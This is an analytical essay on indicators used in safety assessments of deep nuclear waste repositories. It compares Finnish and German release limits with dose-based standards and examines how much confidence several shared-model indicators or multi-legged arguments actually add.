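The plot can also mislead about uranium and radium. Uranium-238 lies far above the line, but its low solubility keeps nearly all of it in the waste. Radium-226 lies far below the line because its half-life is 1,600 years and it takes nine million years to cross the Spanish rock, but uranium crossing the rock keeps producing new radium on the way. The plot is therefore most useful for deciding which radionuclides need closer study.

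### How the indicators can mislead

**Summed radiotoxicity can exceed the initial inventory.** A time-integrated flux does not subtract later decay. Suppose one million becquerels of radium-226 leave the buffer every year. The amount outside the buffer levels off at about 2.3 billion becquerels, when decay balances the supply. After a million years, the time-integrated flux is a trillion becquerels, more than 400 times the amount actually present outside the buffer.

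Decay products can also be more radiotoxic than the radionuclides that produce them. In the clay study, uranium and its longer-lived decay products stay in the precipitate and steadily produce lead-210, which escapes into the clay. Wolf and colleagues warned that the total radiotoxicity leaving the containers might therefore exceed the radiotoxicity at closure.

The same effect weakens one of their own results. They calculated that the clay retains 99.9999% of the radiotoxicity released from the containers over 100 million years. But lead-210 dominates the long-term flux from the containers, and with a half-life of about 22 years it would decay almost anywhere. About 60% of the iodine-129 gets through the same clay. Time-integrated fluxes are more reliable for single radionuclides, or for the total leaving the rock, where short-lived decay products usually contribute little.

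**Opposite flows can cancel.** In the brine-pocket case, only two of the 36 segments in the section with the pockets connect directly to a pocket. At first, contaminated brine flows out of the boreholes in those two segments. After about 30 years, it increasingly flows into boreholes in the other segments. The model counts this inflow as negative, so the section's total flux turns negative even though radioactive material is still moving between boreholes. Smaller compartments would show this movement, but Wolf and colleagues found that a detailed model was harder to explain to non-experts.

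A negative flux can also be an artifact of the model. In the German granite study, uranium-238 appears to flow back into the waste package between about 400,000 and two million years. Plutonium-242 decays into uranium-238 in the buffer, where the model has no solubility limit. The uranium concentration in the buffer rises above the limit inside the package, so the calculated flow reverses.

**Totals that only grow can look alarming.** The Spanish total reaches 680,000 Sv after ten million years, which is less than one millionth of the initial radiotoxicity. Becker and colleagues recommended reporting the fraction instead, but a fraction can be too reassuring. In the Finnish scenario in which the container disappears, only 1.5 millionths of the initial radiotoxicity leaves the rock within a million years, but this includes 98% of the iodine-129. The fraction is small because most of the initial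 radiotoxicity comes from other radionuclides, which decay or stay behind.

**An important process can look irrelevant.** Precipitation inside the waste package holds back uranium, but in several of the granite studies, radiotoxicity was about the same outside the waste form as outside the package. Becker and colleagues explained that decay products more radiotoxic than uranium escape into the buffer and dominate the total there. Without a solubility limit for uranium, far more radiotoxicity could get past the buffer and the rock.

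Wolf and colleagues later inferred from the inventories in their clay study that precipitation played only a minor role. They may be right, but the inventories alone cannot establish this. Repeating the calculation without solubility limits would test the claim directly.

### Indicators for safety functions

Analysts can start with safety functions instead of compartments. Safety functions are the ways in which a repository protects people. One SPIN scheme, which drew partly on Belgian work on a repository in the Boom Clay, listed four: physical containment, slow release, retardation, and dispersion and dilution. Several barriers can serve one function. For example, the buffer slows radionuclides, but it also contributes to physical containment by maintaining chemical conditions that protect the container.

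This scheme's proposed measure of dilution is the maximum flux from the rock divided by the maximum concentration in the aquifer. For the Spanish river, the same calculation gives one million cubic metres a year, which is simply the flow the analysts assumed.

A second scheme reduced the list to three functions, with one indicator for each. Becker and colleagues defined the indicators so that they would not overlap and a low value would always mean good performance. The table gives the results for the German granite study.

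| Safety function | Indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Share of the waste that can release anything | 25% |
| Delay and decay | Share of that waste's initial radiotoxicity that leaves the rock within ten million years | 1.6 millionths |
| Dispersion and dilution | Concentration in biosphere water divided by concentration in the waste package, ignoring decay | 0.48 millionths |

The team suggested that these three numbers might help explain the repository to the public. They are easy to follow, but the 25% is an assumption about the rock rather than a result, and the second number doesn't show what happens to iodine. The third comes almost entirely from two assumed flows, 3.9 cubic metres of water a year past the containers and eight million in the aquifer. Becker and colleagues warned that designing for more dilution would contradict the basic strategy of concentrating and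 containing the waste.

*Development of Safety and Performance Indicators* (Rosca-Bocancea and Schröder, 2016), written for the Dutch OPERA programme, describes another kind of safety-function indicator. Analysts measure or calculate a property of a barrier, such as the temperature near the waste or the swelling pressure of the buffer. They then compare it with an indicator criterion, the maximum or minimum at which the barrier can still do its job. The designers of the clay repository that Wolf and colleagues studied applied such a limit when they spaced the boreholes 50 metres apart to keep the bentonite below 100°C.

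An indicator criterion differs from a safety-related reference value. Bentonite that stays below 100°C meets a condition for working as planned, but its temperature does not show how much radioactive material reaches people. Exceeding 100°C does not necessarily cause a harmful release, but the analyst then needs new evidence before relying on the bentonite.

### What performance indicators can support

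Performance indicators are most useful for deciding which improvements are worth making. The time to diffuse through a buffer rises with the square of its thickness, so doubling the thickness of the Spanish buffer would raise iodine-129's transport time from 73 to about 290 years, which is still negligible compared with its half-life. The same change would raise tin-126's transport time from 330,000 years (about three half-lives) to 1.3 million years (about thirteen).

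Longer-lasting containers also help with some radionuclides much more than others. If the German granite containers lasted 11,000 years instead of 1,000, about 70% of the carbon-14 left at the original failure time would decay before any could escape, compared with only 0.04% of the iodine-129. A longer container life could therefore reduce the German peak dose substantially, but it would mostly delay a release dominated by iodine.

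The indicators also help analysts check their models. For example, the negative uranium flux in the German granite study drew attention to the missing solubility limit in the buffer.

Performance indicators cannot show that a repository is safe, because they have no safety-related reference value. If a developer doubled the number of identical containers, the share of each radionuclide that escapes could stay the same while the total release doubled. A repository can also be safe even if one of its barriers is weak. The rock above the salt repository holds back no iodine in either case, but when the seals work, only 0.19 Sv of iodine reaches the aquifer in a million years.

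## Regulatory limits and supporting arguments

Regulators use complementary indicators either as binding limits or as supporting arguments. Finland and Germany set binding limits on some indicators of release, so an applicant whose repository exceeds one has failed a requirement. Sweden, Switzerland and Britain set their numerical standards as doses or risks. Applicants there can use other indicators as supporting arguments, which the regulator may or may not find convincing.

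### The Finnish release limits

Finland limits the dose to 0.1 millisieverts a year for at least the first several thousand years after closure. The limit applies to the average member of a self-sufficient family or small village near the site, which is assumed to have a small lake and a shallow well. For later times, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) limits the activity of each important radionuclide that may enter the living environment in an average year.

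Becker and colleagues took the limits they used in SPIN from an older STUK guide, YVL 8.4. The table compares them with the limits in STUK's *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018). One gigabecquerel (GBq) is a billion becquerels.

| Radionuclides | YVL 8.4 (GBq per year) | YVL D.5 (GBq per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived alpha emitters: radium, thorium, protactinium, plutonium, americium, curium | 0.03 | 0.03 |
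| Selenium-79, iodine-129, neptunium-237 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Carbon-14, chlorine-36, caesium-135, long-lived uranium | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Niobium-94 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tin-126 | 1 | 1 |
| Technetium-99 | 3 | 3 |
| Zirconium-93 | 10 | 10 |
| Nickel-59 | 30 | 30 |
| Palladium-107 | 100 | 100 |
| Samarium-151 | 100 | No limit |
| Longest averaging period | 1,000 years | 100 years |

Each limit applies to the whole repository, and the ratios of release to limit must add up to less than one, as in SPIN's relative activity flux.

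Suppose a repository releases 50 million Bq of iodine-129, 60 million Bq of carbon-14 and 200 million Bq of tin-126 a year. The ratios of these releases to their limits are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, so the total is 0.9 and the repository passes. Another 6 million Bq of radium-226 would raise the total to 1.1 and the repository would fail, although no radionuclide exceeds half its own limit.

The shorter averaging period makes the newer rule stricter for brief releases. If carbon-14 came out at five times its limit for 100 years and then stopped, the average release would be half the limit over 1,000 years but five times the limit over 100 years. The difference matters most if the buffer fails. Becker and colleagues found that some radionuclides leave spent fuel in a burst when water reaches it, and that a working buffer spreads this burst over a long time.

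STUK probably dropped samarium-151 because its half-life is only about 90 years, so almost none would be left by the time the limits apply. Neither guide gives a limit for calcium-41 or molybdenum-93, which are both long-lived. For SPIN, the Finnish research centre VTT proposed limits of 10 GBq per year for calcium-41 and 0.3 GBq per year for molybdenum-93. Without limits, these two radionuclides add nothing to the total, however much escapes.

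The limits cover what STUK calls the expected evolution of the repository, which includes cases where one or more safety functions degrade. An applicant therefore cannot avoid the limits by calling a leaking container unexpected. STUK separately assesses the probability and consequences of rare events, such as a rock movement that breaks containers.

Although STUK's requirements are binding, an applicant can propose a different solution if it can convincingly demonstrate the same level of safety.

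### How far the limits depend on biosphere models

An applicant can show that a repository meets a release limit by calculating only what leaves the rock, without making assumptions about future diets, but the regulator must first decide how many becquerels are acceptable. The Finnish regulator based the YVL 8.4 limits partly on natural fluxes and partly on models of the future surface environment, so Becker and colleagues concluded that the limits add little information beyond the dose.

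Doses calculated from the SPIN data support this account of where the limits came from. The next table shows the doses that would result if a release exactly at the limit for each radionuclide were mixed into 100,000 cubic metres of water a year, the volume in the Finnish well scenario. The first dose is for someone whose only exposure is drinking 500 litres of the water a year. The second uses the conversion factors of the German granite study, which include food and contaminated ground.

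| Radionuclide | Concentration at the limit (Bq per m³) | Dose from drinking only (millisieverts per year) | Dose with German conversion factor (millisieverts per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 | 3,000 | 0.0009 | 0.30 |
| Caesium-135 | 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.26 |
| Iodine-129 | 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.37 |
| Radium-226 | 300 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| Tin-126 | 10,000 | 0.025 | 87 |

For carbon-14, caesium-135 and iodine-129, the doses from drinking differ by a factor of about 60, but the doses that include food are nearly equal. If the regulator had considered only drinking water, it would have had little reason to set the carbon-14 limit just three times as high as the iodine-129 limit. This suggests that the regulator allowed for food, although three similar doses don't prove it.

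Radium-226 doesn't fit this pattern, and natural fluxes may explain why. SPIN estimated the natural uranium flux from 200 square kilometres of rock under sediment. If radium-226 were in equilibrium with that uranium, its flux would be 0.033 GBq, which is close to the limit of 0.03 GBq.

Tin-126 shows how much the calculated dose depends on the choice of biosphere. The figure of 87 millisieverts combines a small volume of water with a German model in which tin builds up in soil and irradiates people from the ground, so it is not a prediction for Finland. But a regulator who accepted that model and wanted a dose of 0.3 millisieverts would have had to set the tin limit about 300 times lower. A developer working to the Finnish limits doesn't have to argue about these assumptions, because the regulator has already chosen them.

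Becker and colleagues' finding therefore weakens the case for treating the release limits as independent evidence of safety. If the biosphere models behind the limits are wrong, a repository can pass both the dose test and the release test because of the same error. The finding is a weaker objection to using the limits as regulation, because it is useful to settle a disputed assumption once, before anyone knows which applicant will benefit.

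As well as meeting the release limits, applicants must give STUK dose estimates for the later period, using stylised models that cover different ways the surface might develop. They may assume that people will eat and live much as they do today. The Finnish safety case therefore includes assumptions about diet, but the main numerical test for the far future doesn't depend on them.

### Germany's limit on the share that escapes

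Germany's limit involves neither diets nor natural radioactivity. The environment ministry set it in an ordinance on high-level waste disposal, the *Verordnung über Sicherheitsanforderungen an die Endlagerung hochradioaktiver Abfälle* (2020). The limit applies at the edge of the "essential barriers", which the applicant relies on for containment. These are normally a zone of intact rock around the waste. In crystalline rock such as granite, where an applicant may be unable to identify a suitable zone, they can be engineered barriers such as containers and buffers.

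For the expected evolutions of the repository, the applicant has to show that no more than these shares leave the essential barriers:

- a total of 10⁻⁴ (one ten-thousandth) over the assessment period of one million years
- 10⁻⁹ (one billionth) in any year.

In translation, both are shares "of both the mass and the number of atoms of all radionuclides originally emplaced". Radioactive decay products count too.

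The yearly limit mainly prevents short peaks. A repository that released one billionth every year would use up its total allowance in 100,000 years, a tenth of the assessment period. For a steady release over the full million years, the total limit is ten times as strict as the yearly limit.

The mention of both mass and atoms also matters because the count of atoms is the stricter test for iodine. Nearly all the mass of spent fuel is uranium, and an iodine-129 atom weighs about half as much as a uranium atom, so a given mass of iodine contains almost twice as many atoms as the same mass of uranium.

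The 6,640 tonnes of fuel in the Spanish granite study, for example, contain about 1.4 tonnes of iodine-129. If nothing else escaped, the limits would allow the release of 3.6 grams of iodine a year and 360 kilograms in total, a quarter of the repository's iodine. The study's peak release of about two grams a year would meet the yearly limit, but it would break the total limit if it continued for more than about 160,000 years.

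A share of the atoms does not measure harm. The next table shows the largest yearly release of iodine-129 or plutonium-239 that each country's rule would allow from a repository with the Spanish amount of fuel, if that radionuclide were the only one to escape.

| Radionuclide | German limit (GBq per year) | Finnish limit (GBq per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine-129 | 0.024 | 0.1 |
| Plutonium-239 | 15 | 0.03 |

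The German rule is about four times as strict for iodine and 500 times as lenient for plutonium. The leniency is less of a concern because the German limit applies deeper underground and plutonium moves so slowly that most of it decays near the waste. But the comparison shows that the German limit is a performance indicator that the government has made a legal requirement. It measures how well the barriers contain the waste, and a separate assessment has to establish whether what escapes is harmful.

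The German limit also rises in proportion to the amount of waste, so a repository with twice as much may release twice as much, whereas the Finnish limits are the same for any amount.

For these reasons, the German ministry added a test based on dose. Applicants have to estimate the additional dose to individuals, assuming that people live throughout the million years as they do at the time of the application. The dose should be no more than around 10 microsieverts a year for expected evolutions, and no more than 100 for "deviating" evolutions, which are possible but not expected. The first value is a thirtieth of the German limit at the time of SPIN.

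The ordinance calls this dose an "Indikator". Most countries use dose as the main test and measures of containment as support. Germany's central aim is containment, and it uses the dose to check that exposures stay small compared with natural radiation.

The check is necessary because a release of 3.6 grams of iodine-129 a year would meet the yearly containment limit, but its dose could be nearly thirty times the dose value. If that amount entered the small aquifer at Gorleben, the conversion factors that Wolf and colleagues used would give a dose of almost 0.3 millisieverts a year.

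### How the German rule depends on classifying the future

The numerical containment limit applies only to expected evolutions. For deviating evolutions, the applicant must show that the repository keeps its function, but the ordinance gives no number for how much may escape. BUND (2019), a German environmental organisation, criticised the draft on this point, asking for strict requirements on the barriers for deviating evolutions too and for "complete" containment as the aim.

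BUND was right that the gap matters. In the salt repository with failed seals, the dose peaked at 17 microsieverts a year. This is well below the 100 microsieverts for a deviating evolution but above the value of about 10 for an expected one, so whether the repository passes could depend on how the seal failure is classed. The phrase "in the range of" leaves some room for argument about the lower value.

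A numerical containment limit would not have revealed the problem, though. Only about 0.08% of the iodine in that repository left the tunnels and shaft within a million years. If the waste contained roughly as much iodine per tonne as the Spanish fuel, that release would be about 0.3% of the total that the German limit allows. Yet the radiotoxicity concentration came close to its reference value. Extending the existing limit to deviating evolutions would close the formal gap but would not make the assessment much more sensitive to a failure like this one.

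BUND's demand for complete containment has a different weakness. Some iodine diffuses through even very good clay, so an applicant could meet the demand only by defining "complete" as a release below some very small numerical limit.

An assessment period can also leave out an inconvenient result. Germany's assessment period ends at one million years, before the iodine peak in the clay study by Wolf and colleagues. STUK, by contrast, says that evaluations beyond one million years can rest mainly on complementary considerations, such as comparisons with natural analogues.

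### Indicators as supporting arguments

The IAEA's 2012 guide, *The Safety Case and Safety Assessment for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, treats complementary indicators as a way to add confidence and to put doses and risks into context. Its recommendations do not bind national regulators. The guide distinguishes between an objective, such as protecting people, a criterion, such as a limit on dose, and an indicator, which is the calculated quantity that shows whether the repository meets the criterion.

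The IAEA also warned against applying any single comparison too mechanically. To get approval, the developer has to provide several safety functions and optimise the design, as well as keep the dose below the limit. A repository may still be approved if the dose would exceed the limit in some unlikely situation.

Under the guide, reference values may come from regulations on radionuclide concentrations, studies of how the safety functions work, the values and expectations of society, or a sensitivity analysis. For example, if a sensitivity analysis shows that the repository is safe only when a container lasts at least 10,000 years, engineers judge the container against that 10,000-year value.

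Such a reference value is useful, but it depends on the safety assessment. If the model of the rock is too optimistic, the required container life will be too short, and a container that lasts that long will appear to confirm the model. Reference values based on natural radioactivity at least come from measurements made outside the assessment.

The IAEA suggested other kinds of support, including evidence of how groundwater and climate behaved in the past and simple calculations to check a complicated model. It also wanted developers to discuss findings that contradict their case, which matters for complementary indicators because a developer who can choose among several may be tempted to report only the favourable ones. The NEA's reports on safety cases likewise treat complementary indicators as additions to dose and risk.

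National rules differ mainly in how much work they expect these indicators to do:

- **Sweden** limits the yearly risk of harm to one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group. The regulator's advice, from 2008, recommends barrier functions, radionuclide fluxes and environmental concentrations as supplementary indicators. For times beyond 100,000 years, the advice is that a strict comparison with the risk limit is not meaningful, and that the developer should argue from the calculated risk and the supplementary indicators together.
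- **Switzerland** has a dose limit of 0.1 millisieverts a year, which applies for up to a million years.
- **Britain** uses a risk of one in a million a year as a guidance level for the time after a site's authorisation ends. It expects developers to support the calculation with several lines of reasoning. In the Environment Agency's *Disposal facilities for solid radioactive waste*, the agency consulted on replacing separate guidance for near-surface and geological facilities with a joint document for England, Wales and Northern Ireland.
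- **France** applies a dose of 0.25 millisieverts a year as a limit for the first 10,000 years. After that, the same number serves only as a reference value.

The Swedish advice gives supporting indicators the most weight. For the period after 100,000 years, they help decide whether the repository is acceptable, even though the advice sets no numerical values for them. The French rule has a similar effect without adding an indicator, because it changes what happens when a result exceeds its numerical value.

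Finland's regulator, STUK, also asks for complementary considerations "where necessary", including the geological history of the site and "what if" calculations that test how well the barriers would perform. These considerations become more important as the assessment period gets longer.

### Which role is better

The best argument for a limit is that a regulator can enforce it. With a limit, applicants also don't have to argue about what people will eat in the future, and they can't choose a lenient reference value after seeing their results. Outside critics can check compliance by adding up the published releases.

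However, a limit can suggest more precision than the calculation has. Under the Finnish rule, a total of 0.9 passes and 1.1 fails, although uncertainty about groundwater flow or container life may be far greater than that difference. A developer with a total of 1.1 would have a strong incentive to adjust an uncertain input. STUK tries to prevent this by requiring that actual releases be lower than the calculated ones "with a high degree of certainty". A result just below one should therefore already contain a margin, but this depends on how carefully the reviewers check the inputs.

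Limits also work badly outside the conditions for which regulators set them. For example, releases in the German granite study exceeded the Finnish limits even though the dose was low. The German containment limit is easier to apply under other conditions, but only because it does not take harm into account.

A developer can adapt a supporting argument to the site and to new evidence. If geologists find that natural uranium levels are lower than estimated, the developer can change the reference value without waiting for new legislation. Reviewers can also give a weak comparison little weight instead of having to accept or reject it.

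The drawback of this flexibility is that a bad result need not have any consequences. A developer can argue that a flux exceeds its reference value because the reference is unusually strict, and may well be right. But if every unfavourable comparison can be explained and every favourable one counts as confirmation, the indicator cannot change the decision.

A regulator can get much of the benefit of a limit by fixing the comparison in advance, without making rejection automatic. It could agree the indicators, reference values and period with the developer before the calculations begin, and require a published explanation for any result above the reference. This would prevent the developer from choosing a convenient reference afterwards, and would avoid treating results of 0.9 and 1.1 times the reference value as sharply different. The regulator could still be pressured to accept a poor explanation,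 so a firm limit is better where the regulator is weak or the public does not trust it.

### Recent applications

Posiva, the Finnish waste company, will bury spent fuel at Olkiluoto in iron and copper canisters surrounded by bentonite, at a depth of 400 to 450 metres. It has gone furthest in separating supporting arguments from the regulatory limits. Its safety case for the construction licence dealt with the release limits in the main calculations and presented other evidence, such as natural analogues, in a separate report, *Complementary Considerations* (2012).

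SPIN allows a rough comparison of the older Finnish design with the release limits. For one container with a small initial hole, the total of the ratios peaked at about 0.0001. If 2,500 containers had the same hole, the total would be about 0.25, still below one. This is only an illustration, because it uses the YVL 8.4 limits and an analysis from 1999, but it suggests that the design did not need almost every container to be perfect to meet the limits.

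In its review for the construction licence, STUK (2015) concluded that exposure after closure would stay below the regulatory limits "with high probability". In 2021, Posiva applied for an operating licence to run from March 2024 to the end of 2070, according to NEI Magazine's *Posiva repository clears safety review*. The review of this application took much longer than planned. In January 2025, STUK still hoped to finish it well before the end of that year (*Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility in the making*, 2025).

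STUK gave its approval on 4 August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) reported that the authority had found the safety requirements for the licence met. According to Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026), STUK examined safety during operation, safety over the very long term and whether Posiva's organisation was ready to run the facility. Jaakko Leino, who heads the authority's work on nuclear waste, stressed that safety depends on the canister, the clay and the rock together, rather than on any one structure or material.

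The Finnish government granted the licence on 22 October 2026. It is the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026) reported that Posiva must complete its commissioning tests and STUK must approve them before disposal can start, and that nobody had set an opening date.

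Regulatory limits from one country can be used in a supporting argument in another. In its 2011 long-term safety assessment for a repository at Forsmark, the Swedish waste company SKB compared the calculated risk with the Swedish limit and used the Finnish release limits as one of several extra reference values. Exceeding the Finnish limits would have had no legal effect in Sweden. The Swedish government approved the repository in 2022.

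Switzerland and France are at earlier stages, and both plan to build in clay rock. Nagra, the Swiss waste organisation, applied in November 2024 for a general licence, which settles the site and the basic design. In its 2002 safety report on the Opalinus Clay, the rock it has now chosen, Nagra compared the radiotoxicity of its waste and releases with natural levels. The French agency Andra applied in January 2023 for permission to build its Cigéo repository. In its 2005 feasibility study, Andra calculated both the dose and how much of each radionuclide left the clay, which helped to show what the rock contributed.

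The Finnish licence is evidence that a regulator can apply a binding release limit alongside a dose limit throughout a full licensing process, but weaker evidence that the release limit improved the decision. STUK reviewed dose calculations covering thousands of years, the engineering and the organisation at the same time, and its favourable verdict on all of them does not show whether any would have been different without the limit.

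## How much confidence several indicators add

Analysts calculate dose, radiotoxicity concentration and radiotoxicity flux from the same estimate of a repository's release, so a mistake in that estimate affects all three. Wolf and colleagues wrote that the point of using indicators besides dose and risk is to get "additional independent safety statements". If the indicators were independent, an error in one would not affect the others, and three results below their reference values would be far more convincing than one.

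The claim is true in a weaker sense, because the indicators are used to answer different questions. Wolf and colleagues explained that dose concerns people's health, concentration concerns only the drinking water from the aquifer, and flux shows whether the repository significantly affects the groundwater. But the answers can still rest on the same evidence. Similarly, a person's weight and body mass index are used to answer different questions, but a faulty scale makes both measurements wrong.

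### Where the uncertainties enter

In the table, "result" means that an uncertainty affects the indicator's calculated value, and "reference" means that it affects the reference value. The table assumes that analysts compare dose with a legal limit and the other two indicators with natural groundwater.

| Uncertainty | Dose | Concentration | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of waste that can release anything | Result | Result | Result |
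| Container life and how fast the waste dissolves | Result | Result | Result |
| Movement through the buffer and the rock | Result | Result | Result |
| Harm per becquerel swallowed | Result | Result and reference | Result and reference |
| Dilution, and where the release reaches the surface | Result | Result | – |
| Diet, farming and buildup in soil | Result | – | – |
| Natural radionuclides in groundwater | – | Reference | Reference |
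| Natural groundwater flow and the area it drains | – | – | Reference |

The dose also depends on the harm per becquerel because, as Becker and colleagues point out, the biosphere conversion factors include the ingestion dose coefficients. If every coefficient were too low by the same factor, the error would cancel out for concentration and flux, where it affects both sides of the comparison, but not for dose. An error in the coefficient for iodine-129 alone would not cancel out for any of these indicators, because natural groundwater contains hardly any iodine-129.

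The last row weakens the main advantage of the flux indicator, which is that it leaves out the aquifer. For Gorleben, Wolf and colleagues used the same aquifer flow to calculate the flux reference value and to convert the release into a concentration. The two tests are therefore nearly the same, as the results for the failed salt seals showed, and an error in the flow shifts both results by the same factor.

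### One release behind three results

In the Spanish granite study, the concentration curve is the flux curve divided by the river's flow. In the Finnish study, even the dose adds no new information. Becker and colleagues found that the dose and concentration curves differed only by a factor of 0.5, because the dose covers only drinking water. Every sievert per year that leaves the Finnish rock gives 10 microsieverts per cubic metre of water and a dose of 5 microsieverts a year, so any one of the three numbers is enough to calculate the other two.

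An error in the calculated release can therefore go unnoticed however many indicators the analyst reports. Suppose the waste in the Spanish study released fifty times as much as the model calculated, all of it iodine-129. The true concentration would be four times its SPIN reference value, the flux would be 1.3 times its reference value, and the dose would be about 1.5 times the Spanish limit. The published results would still be 8%, 2.7% and about 3% of those levels.

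Mistakes about the rock have the same effect. In the Spanish study, less than 1% of the carbon-14 survives the 39,000 years it takes to leave the rock. If the analysts had missed a fracture that let it through faster, and the trip really took 5,000 years, about 55% would survive. All three indicators would then understate the carbon-14 by a factor of about sixty.

Container life also affects all three indicators. Becker and colleagues found that the barriers significantly delayed the release only in the Swiss study. In the other studies, the assumed container life largely determined when the dose, concentration and flux began to rise.

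### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a repository is unsafe, and that an argument "misleads" if it makes the repository look safe anyway. The probabilities in this example are invented. There is a 5% chance that the shared transport model contains an error serious enough to make every argument mislead. Each argument also has a 10% chance of misleading for a reason of its own, such as a badly chosen reference value. These individual failures are independent of each other and of the shared error.

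If the shared model has a 5% chance of being wrong and each argument's own part has a 10% chance, the probability that a single argument misleads is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Two arguments both mislead if the shared model is wrong, or if it is sound but both arguments' own parts are wrong. The probability of that is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10², or about 6%. Treating the two arguments as independent would wrongly give 0.145², or 2.1%.

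| Number of arguments | Probability that all mislead | Probability if they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 5.95% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.006% |

The second argument helps a lot, but the third adds little, and adding more cannot bring the probability of being misled below 5%. Improving the shared model helps more than adding a third argument. If better site data halved the chance of a shared error, two arguments would mislead in about 3.5% of cases. The same limit applies to several tests of an AI model if one flaw in how the testers question it affects every test.

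A weak argument that does not depend on the transport model can also add more confidence than a strong one that does. Suppose a different kind of evidence misleads in 30% of cases, independently of the model. The probability that it and a single indicator both mislead is then 14.5% × 30%, or about 4.4%, which is lower than indicators alone can reach, however many are used.

None of these figures is the probability that the repository is unsafe, because that probability also depends on how likely the repository seemed to be unsafe before anyone calculated the indicators.

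### Arguments with several legs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software also seldom have enough evidence of one kind, so they support a claim with two or more lines of argument, called legs. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a two-legged argument about the software in the reactor's main protection system.

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) tried to calculate how much confidence a second leg adds. They treated each leg as evidence that supports a claim if certain assumptions hold. For example, an engineer might run a protection system through 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. This gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand emergencies, provided that the simulations represent real emergencies. If the engineer is only 99% sure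 that they do, the doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can reduce the original 1%, but not the doubt about whether the simulations are realistic.

In their main example, the evidence leaves a 10% doubt even when a leg's assumptions hold, and each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false. They assumed cautiously that the claim is false whenever no leg has sound assumptions, and that two sound legs are no better than one. With r as the probability that both sets of assumptions are false, the doubt is at most:

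**Doubt = 0.1 × (1 − r) + r**

A single leg gives 81% confidence. If r is 5%, a second leg raises this to 85.5%. If r is only 1%, as it would be if the assumptions failed independently, confidence reaches 89.1%. If the assumptions always fail together, r is 10% and the second leg adds nothing.

Dose and flux are close to the last case when the main doubt is about the transport model, because both legs depend on that model being correct.

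Combining legs of different kinds can add much more confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood also combined statistical testing, which gave 81% confidence on its own, with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which gave 90%. Together, the two legs gave 98.1%, if the two sets of assumptions fail independently.

But Bloomfield and Littlewood doubted that this kind of independence is common. An engineer who discovers that the tests were unrealistic should also trust the specification less, because the discovery suggests that nobody understood the system well. They cited research showing that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, even though different groups checked each other's work. Repository scientists in different countries read the same papers and use similar models, so agreement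 between national programmes is also weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were independent.

A developer can choose a second leg for the safety argument that avoids a known weakness of the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood expected such a leg to need more evidence, as arguments that assume less usually do. Gathering that evidence still seems a better use of effort than adding another indicator from the same model.

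### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied an argument with a testing leg and a proof leg in more detail. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertainties depend on which, with a probability attached to each link. The proof relies on a correct specification, and the tests rely on a correct "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. Someone who has misunderstood what the system should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

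In one example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and errors in the two tend to occur together. The proof alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the tests alone leave 7.4%. Using both leaves 6.2%, far more than the 0.9% from multiplying the two doubts.

They also gave a more encouraging example, in which each leg leaves a doubt of about 12% and both together leave 4.5%. The text describes errors in the specification and the oracle as positively linked, but the printed probabilities make them negatively linked, so the oracle is more likely to be right when the specification is wrong. Putting those probabilities into the paper's formula reproduces the 4.5%. If the link is reversed, the formula gives about 9%, so most of the improvement depends on the negative link, which an assessor would have to justify.

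A favourable second leg can reduce confidence. In another example, successful tests alone give 99.96% confidence in the claim, but adding a successful proof lowers it to 96.7%. The model assumes that any system will pass a proof against a wrong specification, while fewer than one in a hundred would pass against a correct one. A pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong, and a wrong specification makes an unreliable system more likely.

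The numbers in this example are extreme, and Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce the same effect. But the reasoning applies to repositories. A very low calculated release may come from good barriers or from a model that leaves out an important process. Read and colleagues concluded that the Finnish model's very low uranium levels came from such an omission. A favourable result should make a reviewer trust the model less if that result is much more likely under a faulty model than under a sound one.

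Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* that a proper risk assessment needs a numerical estimate of confidence in each claim. For a repository, most of the probabilities would be guesses, and Bloomfield and Littlewood admitted that assigning values is a "huge difficulty" even for software. An assessor can still use the calculations to find which doubt limits confidence. If adding a fourth indicator barely changes confidence but making the shared error less likely raises it sharply, the exact probabilities matter little in deciding what to study next.

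### Evidence from outside the transport model

The indicators overlap partly because of how analysts choose them. Becker and colleagues tested only indicators that the assessment models could calculate, so they left out the kind of evidence most likely to reveal a fault in those models, such as groundwater age.

Groundwater age is the time since water at a given depth left the surface. Geologists can estimate it from the decay of carbon-14 that the water picked up near the surface. A high age suggests slow flow, and the estimate does not depend on the analyst's model of flow through fractures.

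One weakness is that a sample may be a mixture. Suppose that 99% of the water is so old that it has no carbon-14 left, and 1% arrived recently through a fast fracture. If both have the same concentration of dissolved carbon, the sample has 1% as much carbon-14 as young water and appears to be about 38,000 years old. That average age doesn't show the fast fracture, which matters most for iodine. Old carbon dissolved from minerals in the rock can also make water look older than it is.

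Even an accurate water age measures only how long water took to get down to the sampling point, whereas the safety assessment depends on how long contaminated water will take to get from the waste to the surface. Digging the tunnels, heat from the waste and future ice sheets could all change the flow. Water age also can't be used to estimate how long the containers will last.

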